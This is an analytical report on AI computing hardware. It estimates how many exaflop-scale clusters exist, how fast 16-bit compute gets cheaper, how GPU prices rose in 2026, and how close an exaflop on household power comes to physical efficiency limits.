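Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the stock of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google has the most. The owners are often not the users, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half.

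### From capacity to a number of clusters

Dividing the world's stock of H100-equivalents by 1,000 gives its total capacity, about 35,000 exaflops, but not the number of exascale machines. Nearly half of that capacity is at the 99 sites that Epoch has mapped. The other 18 million or so H100-equivalents are mostly at sites it hasn't mapped, many of them smaller.

The number of those places depends on their average size. There would be 360 if they averaged 50,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about 45 megawatts, and 1,800 if they averaged 10,000. Together with the mapped sites, this suggests that between 500 and 2,000 places have an AI cluster of at least one exaflop, with 1,000 a reasonable single guess. The number of separate clusters could be higher, because cloud companies divide large sites among many customers.

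### Why Microsoft's Eagle is an exception

Almost none of these clusters appear on the TOP500. The best-known exception is Eagle, part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which is exascale by the AI standard but not by the scientific one. Its 14,400 H100s reached 0.56 exaflops on HPL, the scientific benchmark, or 39 teraflops per chip. The same chips have a peak of 14.2 exaflops in the dense 16-bit arithmetic used for AI.

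Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, calculates that the run took 1,950 seconds, about half an hour. Preparing for it took longer. ServeTheHome, a hardware news site, reports that Microsoft's testing team had the machine for only three days, but three days on 14,400 chips is about a million chip-hours that the company could have sold or used for training.

Eagle was also only part of a larger system. In 2024 Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said Microsoft was adding the equivalent of five Eagles every month, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft deploying equivalent of five 561 petaflops supercomputers every month*. That is 72,000 H100s a month. At Eagle's efficiency, a measured FP64 exaflop takes about 25,700 H100s, so Microsoft was installing enough for one every 11 days. Microsoft never submitted a bigger run to TOP500, whose *Microsoft Azure* page still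 lists one system, which fell from third place in November 2023 to seventh in November 2026 with the same score.

Pilz and colleagues point out that companies also have commercial reasons to stay off the list. A company can advertise one new machine in a blog post without revealing to competitors how many others it has. AI customers also learn little from a good HPL score, because it measures performance in 64-bit arithmetic, which they don't use.

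### Why an AI cluster can't simply replace a scientific machine

Colossus 2 has 1,500 exaflops at 16 bits. As with Argonne's planned Solstice, whether it could reach an exaflop at 64 bits, the TOP500's standard for exascale, depends on which Blackwell chips it contains. About 590,000 chips would fill 8,200 racks. If they were all GB200s, the site would have a 64-bit peak of about 24 exaflops, almost nine times LineShine's. If they were all GB300s, the peak would be about 0.8 exaflops, and the largest AI site in the world would fall short of exascale.

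Some GPU clusters lack the fast network that a large, tightly linked calculation needs, although Pilz and colleagues say that owners can usually add one for 10% to 20% of the cluster's cost. Access is a harder problem for scientists. They can rent AI chips from cloud companies, but renting more than a few thousand at once, even briefly, can be too expensive for a university.

Scientific machines are also poor substitutes for AI clusters. Japan's Fugaku scores 0.44 exaflops on HPL, not far behind Eagle, but Eagle is nearly seven times faster in 8-bit arithmetic because Fugaku has no chips designed for AI.

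The scientific and AI counts overlap, so adding them would count some machines twice. All five ranked machines also exceed an exaflop at 16-bit precision, and El Capitan alone has the computing power of about 44,000 H100s.

| Definition of an exascale computer | Number |
|---|---|
| Measured FP64 exaflop, on the TOP500 | 5 |
| FP64 exaflop, including unranked Chinese machines | 5 to 8 |
| 16-bit exaflop, in Epoch's cluster database | 23 to 320, probably just over 100 |
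| 16-bit exaflop, worldwide in late 2026 | about 500 to 2,000 |

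## Measuring how fast an exaflop gets cheaper

At the end of 2025, the chips for a 16-bit exaflop cost between $11 million and $16 million, and a dollar was buying roughly 40% more computing each year. The usual measure is price-performance, or computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar. Published estimates of its growth range from about 30% to 50% a year, mostly because analysts counted different things.

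### From a data sheet to a trend

The latest estimate, from Epoch AI, covers 24 types of AI chip sold from 2023 through 2025. Epoch first multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 1.58 × 10^16 "bit-operations" a second. Its 8-bit speed converts to the same figure, so Epoch can use this unit to compare chips that use different number formats.

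Few AI chips have a list price, so Epoch next estimates each chip's price from reported deals, executives' statements and the value of large orders. It puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, and gives every other chip a single price for the whole period. These prices exclude the server. Google and Amazon build chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch prices those chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners.

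Epoch then adds up the bit-operations of all the chips sold in a quarter and divides by the total spent on them. Popular chips therefore count for more. These are the figures for the last quarter of 2025:

| Chip | Bit-operations per dollar (H100 = 1) | Spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 2.33 | 32.0 |
| GB200 | 1.76 | 15.5 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.3 |
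| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| Others | 2.42 | 9.0 |

Weighted by spending, the average performance per dollar is 2.3 times that of an H100. An H100 at $26,000 provides 6.1 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar, so the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second.

Epoch converts all spending to 2025 dollars with the consumer price index, which raises the growth rate from 45% to 49% a year. No price index exists specifically for AI equipment. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* also uses the consumer index, on the grounds that it shows what else the money could have bought.

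The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of price-performance:

ln(price-performance) = *a* + *bt*

where *t* is time in years. The slope *b* comes out at about 0.40, and e^0.40 is 1.49, hence 49% a year. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.40, or 1.7 years. Epoch gives a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, which it gets by refitting the line to many random resamples of the data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still uses 49%.

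Price-performance grew at close to the fitted rate of 49% a year for hardly any of the period. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers were mostly choosing H100s at nearly constant prices. It then roughly doubled each year as spending moved to the newer Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300. Between the first quarter and the last it rose 2.5-fold, or 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher because the fitted line starts well below the first quarter's true value.

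### How 4-bit arithmetic inflates the result

Bit-operations are a fair unit only if a chip's speed doubles whenever the numbers halve in length, and the GB300's doesn't. It does 2.5 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, or 4 × 10^16 bit-operations a second, the same as a GB200. But Nvidia gave it extra circuits for 4-bit numbers, and its dense 4-bit speed is 15 petaflops, or 6 × 10^16 bit-operations a second. Epoch's figures for the chip match the higher number.

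For 16-bit work, the GB300's score should therefore be two-thirds of 2.33, or 1.55, which makes it slightly worse value than the GB200 it replaced. Over half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025 went on GB300s, so refitting the same twelve quarters with the corrected score reduces the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year.

The higher figure is reasonable for a company that runs its models in 4-bit arithmetic, but too high for forecasting the price of a 16-bit exaflop.

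### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI's earlier figures were lower. Its headline rate before the 2026 revision was 37% a year, and *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reported an even lower rate. For an earlier comparison of leading chips, Epoch divided the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so the result also depended on how quickly the rest of the server got cheaper. It adjusted for inflation with a producer price index instead of the consumer price index.

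| Chips | Arithmetic counted | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs of all kinds, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 |
| AI chips, 2010–2023 | 32-bit | 39% | 2.1 |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 |
| 24 AI chips weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | bit-operations | 49% | 1.7 |
| The same, with the GB300 at its 16-bit speed | 16-bit | 40% | 2.1 |

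The top row comes from a 2022 study in which Epoch AI compared several selections of GPUs from one dataset. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that AI researchers commonly used and 2.95 years for the best-value GPU of each month. Epoch suspected that the faster rate partly reflected laboratories switching to better chips, rather than the chips themselves improving. A trend weighted by sales has the same weakness.

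In 2022 Epoch considered a doubling time below two years implausible, but its current estimate is 1.7 years. Both can be right, because the older study counted general 32-bit arithmetic, which missed most of the benefit of tensor cores. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the source of the second row, warns that counting in 32 bits is biased against specialised AI chips. The effect can be large. In 2019 the research group AI Impacts found doubling times of 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 3.0 years for 16-bit and 1.8 years for 16-bit with a combined multiply-and-add operation.

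The strongest rival estimate is 41%, from Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT. For *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), they collected data on 102 Nvidia chips and kept each number format separate. They used launch prices without adjusting for inflation, so the figure would be a few points higher in real terms. Counting sparse arithmetic would raise the 41% to 50%. They criticise "Huang's law", the claim by Nvidia's chief executive that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, for mixing 16-bit speeds with 4-bit ones. Some of that improvement comes from using shorter numbers, and chipmakers can't keep halving their length.

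Even the 16-bit trend includes some one-time gains. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit hardware and tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2016 and 2017, together made its chips about ten times faster at 16-bit arithmetic.

Still, the 16-bit estimates agree well. Epoch calculates that a GB300 offers 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100, a data-centre chip from 2016. At the GB300's 16-bit speed, the factor is about 25, or growth of 43% a year over nine years. For a 16-bit exaflop, the best single estimate is that performance per dollar grows 40% a year.

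### The price of a 16-bit exaflop

A 16-bit exaflop is 10^18 × 16, or 1.6 × 10^19, bit-operations a second. At Epoch's average for the end of 2025,

1.6 × 10^19 ÷ 1.4 × 10^12 = about $11 million in chips.

That figure is too low for most buyers. Counting the GB300 at its 16-bit speed raises it to $14 million. The average also includes Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, which outsiders can't get. A customer buying only Nvidia chips would have paid about $16 million.

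The chips also need servers and a network, which roughly double the cost by Epoch's formula for clusters.

| Basis | Chips | Working cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's average | $11 million | $23 million |
| GB300 at its 16-bit speed | $14 million | $28 million |
| Nvidia chips only, 16-bit speed | $16 million | $33 million |

The data centre building adds about $10 million to the cost of an exaflop, assuming construction costs $12 million per megawatt, in line with recent projects. An exaflop takes about 400 GB200 chips, which together with their servers draw roughly 0.8 megawatts. The building will outlast several generations of chips, so charging all of it to one cluster overstates the cost.

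An organisation with $1 million to spend would therefore need 23 to 33 times as much. These prices are from 2025, and Epoch's series ends before the shortages of 2026.

### Renting the same capacity

Renting an exaflop of H100s (1,010 chips) costs about $3,000 to $4,000 an hour. The range is wide because advertised prices are higher than what many customers pay. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised price of $3.92 per H100 per hour in November 2026, or $3,960 for an exaflop. For customers who reserve in advance, it gives $3.26 per chip, or $3,290 for an exaflop. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of actual deals, which was $2.74 per chip in mid-October, or $2,770 for an exaflop.

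Newer chips don't make an exaflop cheaper to rent. Sarı's median price for the B200, a Blackwell chip with a bit more than twice the H100's 16-bit speed, is $7.99 an hour. An exaflop takes about 440 of them, which cost about $3,500 an hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that by late November the B200 had reached $9.52 an hour in a different index, while the H100 was at $2.95.

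At these rates, a year of continuous rental costs $24 million to $35 million, about as much as buying the cluster. Renting makes sense for a job that lasts weeks, but buying is much cheaper for an organisation that can keep the machine busy for several years, even after it pays for electricity and staff.

Rental prices also offer a check on the trend in purchase prices. An H100 rental price index from the research firm SemiAnalysis fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. That is equivalent to 42% more computing per dollar each year, close to the purchase trend. But nearly all of the fall came before August 2025, and part of it came from the end of an earlier shortage.

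Rents have since gone up. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that a rush of demand from AI companies had raised H100 rents by 40%. Computers normally lose value as they age, but the H100 was by then a four-year-old design.

### Why the 64-bit exaflop isn't following

The scientific exascale machines cost far more. Even El Capitan, at $330 million per measured exaflop, cost at least ten times as much as a 16-bit cluster. Nvidia's new chips have made 64-bit speed more expensive:

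| Chip | Chips for a 64-bit exaflop at peak | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 14,900 | $390 million |
| GB200 | 25,000 | $930 million |
| GB300 | 720,000 | $30 billion |

(The GB200 and GB300 prices, about $37,000 and $42,000, are the ones that Epoch's figures imply.)

The reason is that the 64-bit multipliers used for science compete for chip space with the 16-bit multipliers used for AI. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits and a 16-bit number has 11, counting one in each that the computer doesn't store. A multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of digits, so one 64-bit multiplier takes up about as much room as 23 16-bit ones. Nvidia's largest chips are already close to the maximum size that a factory can print in one piece, so any space used for science leaves less for AI, and AI companies buy most of the chips.

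Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips peaked with the H100 in 2022. Rubin, the generation after the GB300, recovers to about half the H100's speed.

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that AMD's best chip of 2025 was 63 times faster than Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic, though seven times slower at 32-bit. Laboratories can therefore still buy fast 64-bit chips, but only as long as a manufacturer keeps serving this small market.

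### Imitating 64-bit arithmetic with short numbers

Scientists can also get 64-bit accuracy out of AI hardware. The Ozaki scheme, which the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues published in 2012, cuts each long number into short slices, multiplies the slices and adds up the results. It is the same idea as long multiplication. To work out 1,234 × 5,678 with a machine that can only multiply two-digit numbers, split them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78:

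- 12 × 56 = 672, worth 6,720,000 in its proper place
- 12 × 78 + 34 × 56 = 2,840, worth 284,000
- 34 × 78 = 2,652

The total is 7,006,652, which is exactly right.

On an AI chip, the slices are 8-bit whole numbers, each holding 7 binary digits and a sign, so eight slices cover the 53 binary digits of a 64-bit number. One 64-bit matrix multiplication then becomes many 8-bit ones. Multiplying every pair of slices would take 64 multiplications, but a program can skip the pairs that are too small to affect the answer, which leaves 36. The 8-bit steps need no rounding, because each product has at most 14 binary digits and the chip adds the products in 32-bit registers, which can hold the sum of about 131,000 of them. The program rounds only when it combines the 36 results.

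Imitation 64-bit arithmetic therefore runs at most at the chip's 8-bit speed divided by 36. On an H100 that limit is 1,979 ÷ 36, or 55 teraflops, which is less than the 67 teraflops of its own 64-bit circuits. A GB200 does about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its limit is 139 teraflops, compared with 40 from its 64-bit circuits. An imitation 64-bit exaflop would take about 7,200 GB200s and cost $270 million. The GB300 is less suited to this method because Nvidia also cut its 8-bit whole-number speed, so programmers have to use floating-point slices, which hold fewer digits each.

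The scheme works only for multiplying matrices, so it doesn't help the many scientific simulations that spend their time on other operations or waiting for memory. It also needs more slices when a row contains both very large and very small numbers, because all the numbers in a row share one scale. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the HPL test, so a chip with good 8-bit speed could in principle score well on it, but the TOP500's organisers would have to decide whether imitating 64-bit arithmetic satisfies HPL's 64-bit rule.

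### Graphics cards got more expensive in 2026

The nearest thing to a GB200 rack that a household can buy is the RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest card for games, which has a dense 16-bit speed of about 210 teraflops. At its launch price, the 4,800 cards needed for an exaflop would have cost $9.5 million, less than the equivalent data-centre chips.

Few people can buy the RTX 5090 at that price now. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* compares the card's price on 1 September 2026 with its price a year earlier and at launch. Two weeks later, only third-party sellers had any, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. The site's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* gives the price in November.

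| Date | US price of an RTX 5090 |
|---|---|
| January 2025 (launch) | $1,999 |
| September 2025 | $2,250 |
| June 2026 (median) | $4,299 |
| 1 September 2026 | $4,999 |
| Mid-September 2026, third-party sellers | about $6,400 and up |
| 15 November 2026 | $6,599 |

Prices also rose outside the United States. In Germany, the cheapest RTX 5090 cost over €5,200 in September, about 2.5 times Nvidia's official price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). Cheaper models have gone up too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest in-stock prices in ten countries, found an average rise of 35% in three months.

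The main cause is a shortage of memory chips. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that sit beside the processor, while gaming cards use a cheaper kind called GDDR. The same few companies make both in similar factories, and high-bandwidth memory is more profitable. Micron, one of the manufacturers, estimates that it also takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory. When companies switch production to it, they therefore lose more gigabytes of ordinary memory than they gain of high-bandwidth memory. A new factory takes two years or more to build.

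Memory probably doesn't account for the whole increase. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so a rise of $3,000 would be an extra $94 per gigabyte. The card is also useful for AI, so gamers have to compete with buyers who could rent it out. Sarı's median rent for one is $0.72 an hour. At that rate, an owner who rented it out constantly would earn back $5,000 in less than ten months, before electricity and fees.

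### How many years of progress the rise cancels

A price rise can be converted into lost years:

years lost = log₂(new price ÷ old price) × doubling time

The price increase from $1,999 to $4,999 is a factor of 2.5, or 1.3 doublings. At Epoch's rate of one doubling every 1.7 years, it cancels 2.2 years of progress. The rate for GPUs of all kinds, one doubling every 2.5 years, is the better guide for a gaming card, and at that rate the increase cancels 3.3 years. At the November price of $6,599, these figures rise to 2.9 and 4.3 years.

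The card itself didn't improve between its launch and September 2026, while the trend would have delivered another 20 months of gains. A household buying it at $4,999 was therefore four to five years behind the trend from the launch price.

Some of this should be temporary. Memory shortages have often ended in gluts, because high prices pay for new factories that open at about the same time. Graphics cards sold for two or three times their list prices during the cryptocurrency mining boom of 2021, and were back near list price by the second half of 2022. H100 rents followed the same pattern when they fell after 2023. By 30 November 2026, the German site Hardwareluxx was reporting that RTX 5090 prices had begun to fall, though Schilling, in *GeForce RTX 5090*, left open how far they would fall.

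High prices could last if AI demand keeps growing faster than factories can expand. As long as sales of AI chips keep growing at their present rate, memory companies and Nvidia have better uses for their capacity than gaming cards. The cryptocurrency boom ended when mining became unprofitable, whereas AI companies have signed contracts for years ahead. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that even before the shortage, the amount of memory per dollar on Nvidia's data-centre chips grew by only 9% a year, less than a quarter of the rate for 16-bit speed.

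Household buyers are more likely to face a delay of two to four years than a permanent change in the trend. Chip technology is still improving with each generation, and an AI slowdown would free a lot of capacity at once. But the trend may not return to normal until new memory factories open late in the decade, and prices have fallen too little and too recently to show that the return has begun.

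## Checking the power supply and the physical limits

Even if a 16-bit exaflop cost only $10,000, no ordinary household could run one today. An exaflop of Nvidia's GB200 chips, with their servers, draws about 0.8 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt powers roughly a million American homes, so 0.8 megawatts would power about 800. Running the machine all year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $700,000. An exaflop at home therefore depends on price and also on energy efficiency, which has its own trend and, eventually, a physical limit.

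### Operations per joule

A watt is one joule per second, so a machine's speed per watt equals the number of operations it performs per joule. JUPITER reaches one FP64 exaflop on 15.8 megawatts, or 63 billion operations per joule. TOP500 publishes the power figures needed to do the same calculation for the other ranked machines.

| Machine | FP64 operations per joule (billions) | Megawatts per measured exaflop |
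|---|---|---|
| KAIROS, Toulouse | 73.3 | 13.6 |
| JUPITER | 63.3 | 15.8 |
| El Capitan | 60.9 | 16.4 |
| Frontier | 55.0 | 18.2 |
| LineShine | 52.1 | 19.2 |
| Aurora | 26.2 | 38.2 |

Of the five exascale machines, only Aurora needs more than 20 megawatts per exaflop, the target American planners set in 2008. KAIROS leads the November 2026 Green500, which ranks the TOP500 machines by energy efficiency. It runs at 3 petaflops on about 42 kilowatts, so it is far too small to be exascale.

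Small machines have an advantage on this list. TOP500 (2026) notes that the second-placed machine, ROMEO-2025, has the same design as KAIROS and is slightly less efficient because it is larger. JUPITER, which uses the same Nvidia chips, is over 300 times faster than KAIROS and 14% less efficient.

Whole machines are much less efficient than their chips. By Cozma's figures, LineShine's processor does 87 billion operations per joule at its peak, but the complete machine does only 52 billion, because it runs below its peak speed on HPL and its processors use only about 31 of its 42 megawatts.

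The Green500 record for energy efficiency has risen by less than 1% in the two years since November 2024. Before that, it rose from 2.5 billion operations per joule in November 2012 to 72.7 billion in November 2024, according to TOP500 (2024). That is growth of 32% a year.

Efficiency has stalled mainly for lack of better chips for 64-bit arithmetic. The ten most efficient machines in November 2026 all use either Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, or AMD's MI300A. These designs date from 2022 and 2023, and Nvidia's later chips are worse at 64-bit work. Newer AMD chips could end the stall once laboratories install them.

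### AI chips have improved mostly at short numbers

An H100 does 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. Newer chips are only a little better.

| Chip | Maximum power (watts) | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 1.4 | 2.8 | none |
| GB200 | 1,200 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| GB300 | 1,400 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Rubin | 2,300 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

(Trillions of dense operations per joule, at peak speed.)

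Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, write that Rubin improves so little on 16-bit work because Nvidia doubled the width of its tensor cores for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but left it unchanged for 16-bit ones. They also report that owners can limit the chip to 1,800 watts, the setting Nvidia considers most efficient. Even if the chip lost no speed at that setting, it would reach only 2.2 trillion 16-bit operations per joule.

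The best of these 16-bit figures is therefore about 1.5 times the H100's after four years, or growth of roughly 10% a year. In 8-bit arithmetic, Rubin's figure is 2.7 times the H100's, or growth of 28% a year.

The usual estimate is higher. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gave roughly 40% a year in November 2026. But the most efficient 16-bit chip Rahman found, Meta's MTIA, already did up to 2.1 trillion operations per joule, the same as a GB200. The 40% rate comes from a longer period, which included the arrival of tensor cores, and it looks optimistic for future gains in 16-bit arithmetic.

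### What an exaflop at home requires

On the weakest household supply, 1.5 kilowatts, an exaflop needs

10^18 ÷ 1,500 = 6.7 × 10^14 operations per joule,

which is about 470 times the H100's efficiency and 320 times the GB200's. The date when chips reach it depends on the rate of improvement. One candidate is Epoch's 40% a year. For a slower rate, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for GPUs in 32-bit arithmetic. That is 29% a year, close to the 27% that the Green500 record has averaged since 2012 with the recent stall included.

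| Household supply | Gain needed over the GB200 | At 40% a year | At 29% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kW, all for the chips | 160 times | 2042 | 2046 |
| 1.5 kW, all for the chips | 320 times | 2044 | 2049 |
| 1.5 kW, with Epoch's allowance for servers | 580 times | 2045 | 2051 |

The last row adds the 82% that Epoch allows for the rest of an H100's server and network. A home computer would need less networking than a data centre and no separate cooling plant, but it would still need memory, fans and a power supply. The correct figure for a 1.5-kilowatt socket is therefore probably between the last two rows.

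These dates assume that 16-bit efficiency returns to its older trend. If it kept growing at 10% a year, a 1.5-kilowatt exaflop computer would not be possible until the 2080s. If 4-bit arithmetic were enough for a household, its computer would need only 44 times Rubin's efficiency, which growth of 40% a year would reach in 2038.

A 1.5-kilowatt computer gives off as much heat as an electric heater of the same power, and reducing that heat would slow the calculation. Running it all year would use 13,000 kilowatt-hours, more than the average American home uses for everything else.

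### Landauer's limit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing information must release heat. A bit that could have been 0 or 1 and is now certainly 0 has lost one of its two possible states. The laws of thermodynamics don't allow that disorder to vanish, so it has to reappear as heat in the surroundings. The minimum heat for each erased bit is

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, slightly above room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

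Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. An H100 uses 7 × 10^−13 joules per 16-bit operation, enough to erase about 250 million bits at that limit. The household exaflop computer could use only 1.5 × 10^−15 joules per operation, which is still enough to erase about 500,000 bits. A simple 16-bit multiplier has only a few thousand transistors, so Landauer's limit would easily allow an exaflop at home, but the practical limits of transistors and wires are much tighter.

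### The limit for conventional chips

Nearly all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), a way of building logic from pairs of transistors. Ho and his co-authors estimated how efficient a CMOS chip could ever become, to within about a factor of ten. They considered 4-bit arithmetic, because it needs the least energy, and examined three ways chips lose energy.

*Switching transistors.* A transistor that stored a bit with only Landauer's minimum energy would make constant errors. Reliable storage needs 10 to 100 times more energy, which a conventional chip turns into heat each time a transistor switches. Ho and colleagues put the lowest achievable energy between 3 × 10^−20 and 10^−18 joules per switch.

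They then estimated how many transistors switch per operation. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and roughly a tenth of them change state in a typical step, so the minimum is about 30 switches per operation. Real chips also need circuits to control the arithmetic, and in an H100 this overhead is at least tenfold. The range for an ideal chip is therefore 30 to 3,000 switches per operation.

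*Charging wires.* Each signal has to charge the wire that carries it, which probably now uses more energy than the transistors do. The cost per operation is

*E* = *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

where *C* is the wire's capacitance per metre (how much charge it takes up), *L* is the average length of a wire, *N* is the number of wires charged and *V* is the voltage. Capacitance per metre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, though the authors allow for a tenfold improvement. They also allow for wires as short as 12.5 nanometres, against about 240 today.

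Lowering the voltage offers the largest saving because energy use scales with the square of the voltage. Cutting it from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would reduce the energy 49-fold. Below 0.1 volts, a transistor conducts almost as well when off as when on, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the gain.

A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. With an older type of transistor, an 80-billion-transistor chip like the H100 would lose about 520 watts this way. FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon, reduce that to about 0.01 watts, so the final model omits leakage.

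At the midpoint of every range, transistors and wires each lose about 5 × 10^−17 joules per operation, which gives roughly 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Because the true values are unlikely to all be at the midpoint, Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times and added the two losses in each draw. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, which is lower than the midpoint calculation because the larger loss dominates each total. One standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction.

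### How close an exaflop at home comes to the limit

Converting the limit to longer numbers requires an assumption about how energy per operation grows with their length. Ho and colleagues assume that it grows with the square of the length, as the size of a multiplier does. A 16-bit operation then uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and a 64-bit operation uses 256 times as much. This gives limits of 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule at 16 bits and 1.8 × 10^13 at 64 bits.

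That may be slightly pessimistic, because the computer multiplies only the significant digits and adds the exponents. Squaring the number of significant digits (11 and 53) gives a lower energy estimate, though it ignores the circuits that line numbers up before adding them. The most optimistic assumption is that energy grows only in proportion to a number's length, which is true of storing and moving numbers but not of multiplying them.

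| Energy grows with | Power for a 16-bit exaflop | Power for a 64-bit exaflop |
|---|---|---|
| the square of total length | 3.4 kW | 54 kW |
| the square of the significant digits | 1.6 kW | 37 kW |
| total length | 0.85 kW | 3.4 kW |

A 16-bit exaflop computer running from a household socket would therefore be close to the physical limit under any of these assumptions. If we use Ho and colleagues' own scaling and treat their uncertainty as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that such a computer is physically possible is about 30% at 1.5 kilowatts and 47% at 3 kilowatts. The same method gives a 64-bit version a chance of 1% to 4%, because it would need over 10,000 times JUPITER's efficiency and the central estimate of the limit is only about 290 times JUPITER's.

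The limit also makes the dates above less likely. Starting from the GB200, 16-bit efficiency would reach the central estimate of the limit in 2041 if it improves 40% a year, or in 2046 at 29%. Either trend would have to continue past that estimate to run an exaflop on 1.5 kilowatts. Progress would probably slow well before then, because each further gain would be harder to get.

Transistors also switch more slowly at lower voltages. A chip designed for the greatest efficiency would do fewer operations per second, so an exaflop would need more silicon and cost more. Owners of AI chips already face a mild version of this trade-off. Running Rubin at 2,300 watts instead of 1,800 raises a rack's power by 20% but its speed by much less, according to Chu and colleagues.

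### Transistors no longer shrink easily

For decades, smaller transistors also ran at lower voltages, so engineers could fit more of them on a chip without making it hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s because lowering the voltage further would have made the transistors leak too much current. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that computing efficiency doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards.

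Transistors are also shrinking slowly now. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected that the gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring transistors' gates, would fall only from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. Even if transistors shrank that much in both directions, a chip could hold only 1.6 times as many in the same area.

Rubin has 4.2 times as many transistors as the H100 (336 billion versus 80 billion), and its maximum power is 3.3 times higher. Most of its advantage in operations per joule comes from using numbers with fewer bits, and there is little room to go below 4 bits.

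### Fetching a number costs more than multiplying it

The CMOS limit covers only the wires inside the arithmetic unit. A computer also has to fetch numbers from memory, which becomes the larger problem at the efficiency a household needs.

Ho and colleagues estimate that reading from ordinary memory takes about 5 × 10^−12 joules per bit, or 8 × 10^−11 joules for a 16-bit number. An exaflop computer running on household power would have only 1.5 × 10^−15 joules for each operation, so fetching one 16-bit number from memory would use as much energy as about 53,000 operations.

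Matrix multiplication can reduce the energy spent fetching data per operation by using each number many times. If a chip keeps a square block of results, *b* numbers on each side, in its internal memory, it does about *b* operations for every number it fetches. For memory to use no more power than the arithmetic, *b* would have to be about 53,000. At four bytes per result, the block would fill 11 gigabytes. LineShine's processor has 228 megabytes of shared cache, which is large by current standards.

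This obstacle would shrink quickly if memory used less energy. If each fetch used a tenth of the energy, *b* could be a tenth as large and the block would need only about 110 megabytes.

Other work gains much less from reuse. When a language model answers a single user, the computer usually has to fetch each weight for every word or part of a word, and does only two operations with it. If 1.5 kilowatts went entirely to fetching, the computer could do about 38 trillion operations a second, or 0.004% of an exaflop.

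Memory capacity and bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can fetch data) have also grown more slowly than the speed of low-precision arithmetic. The table compares the H100's figures, from a data sheet hosted by Cisco, with NVIDIA's figures for Rubin.

| | H100 | Rubin | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 0.99 | 4 | 4.0 times |
| 8-bit speed (petaflops) | 1.98 | 17.5 | 8.8 times |
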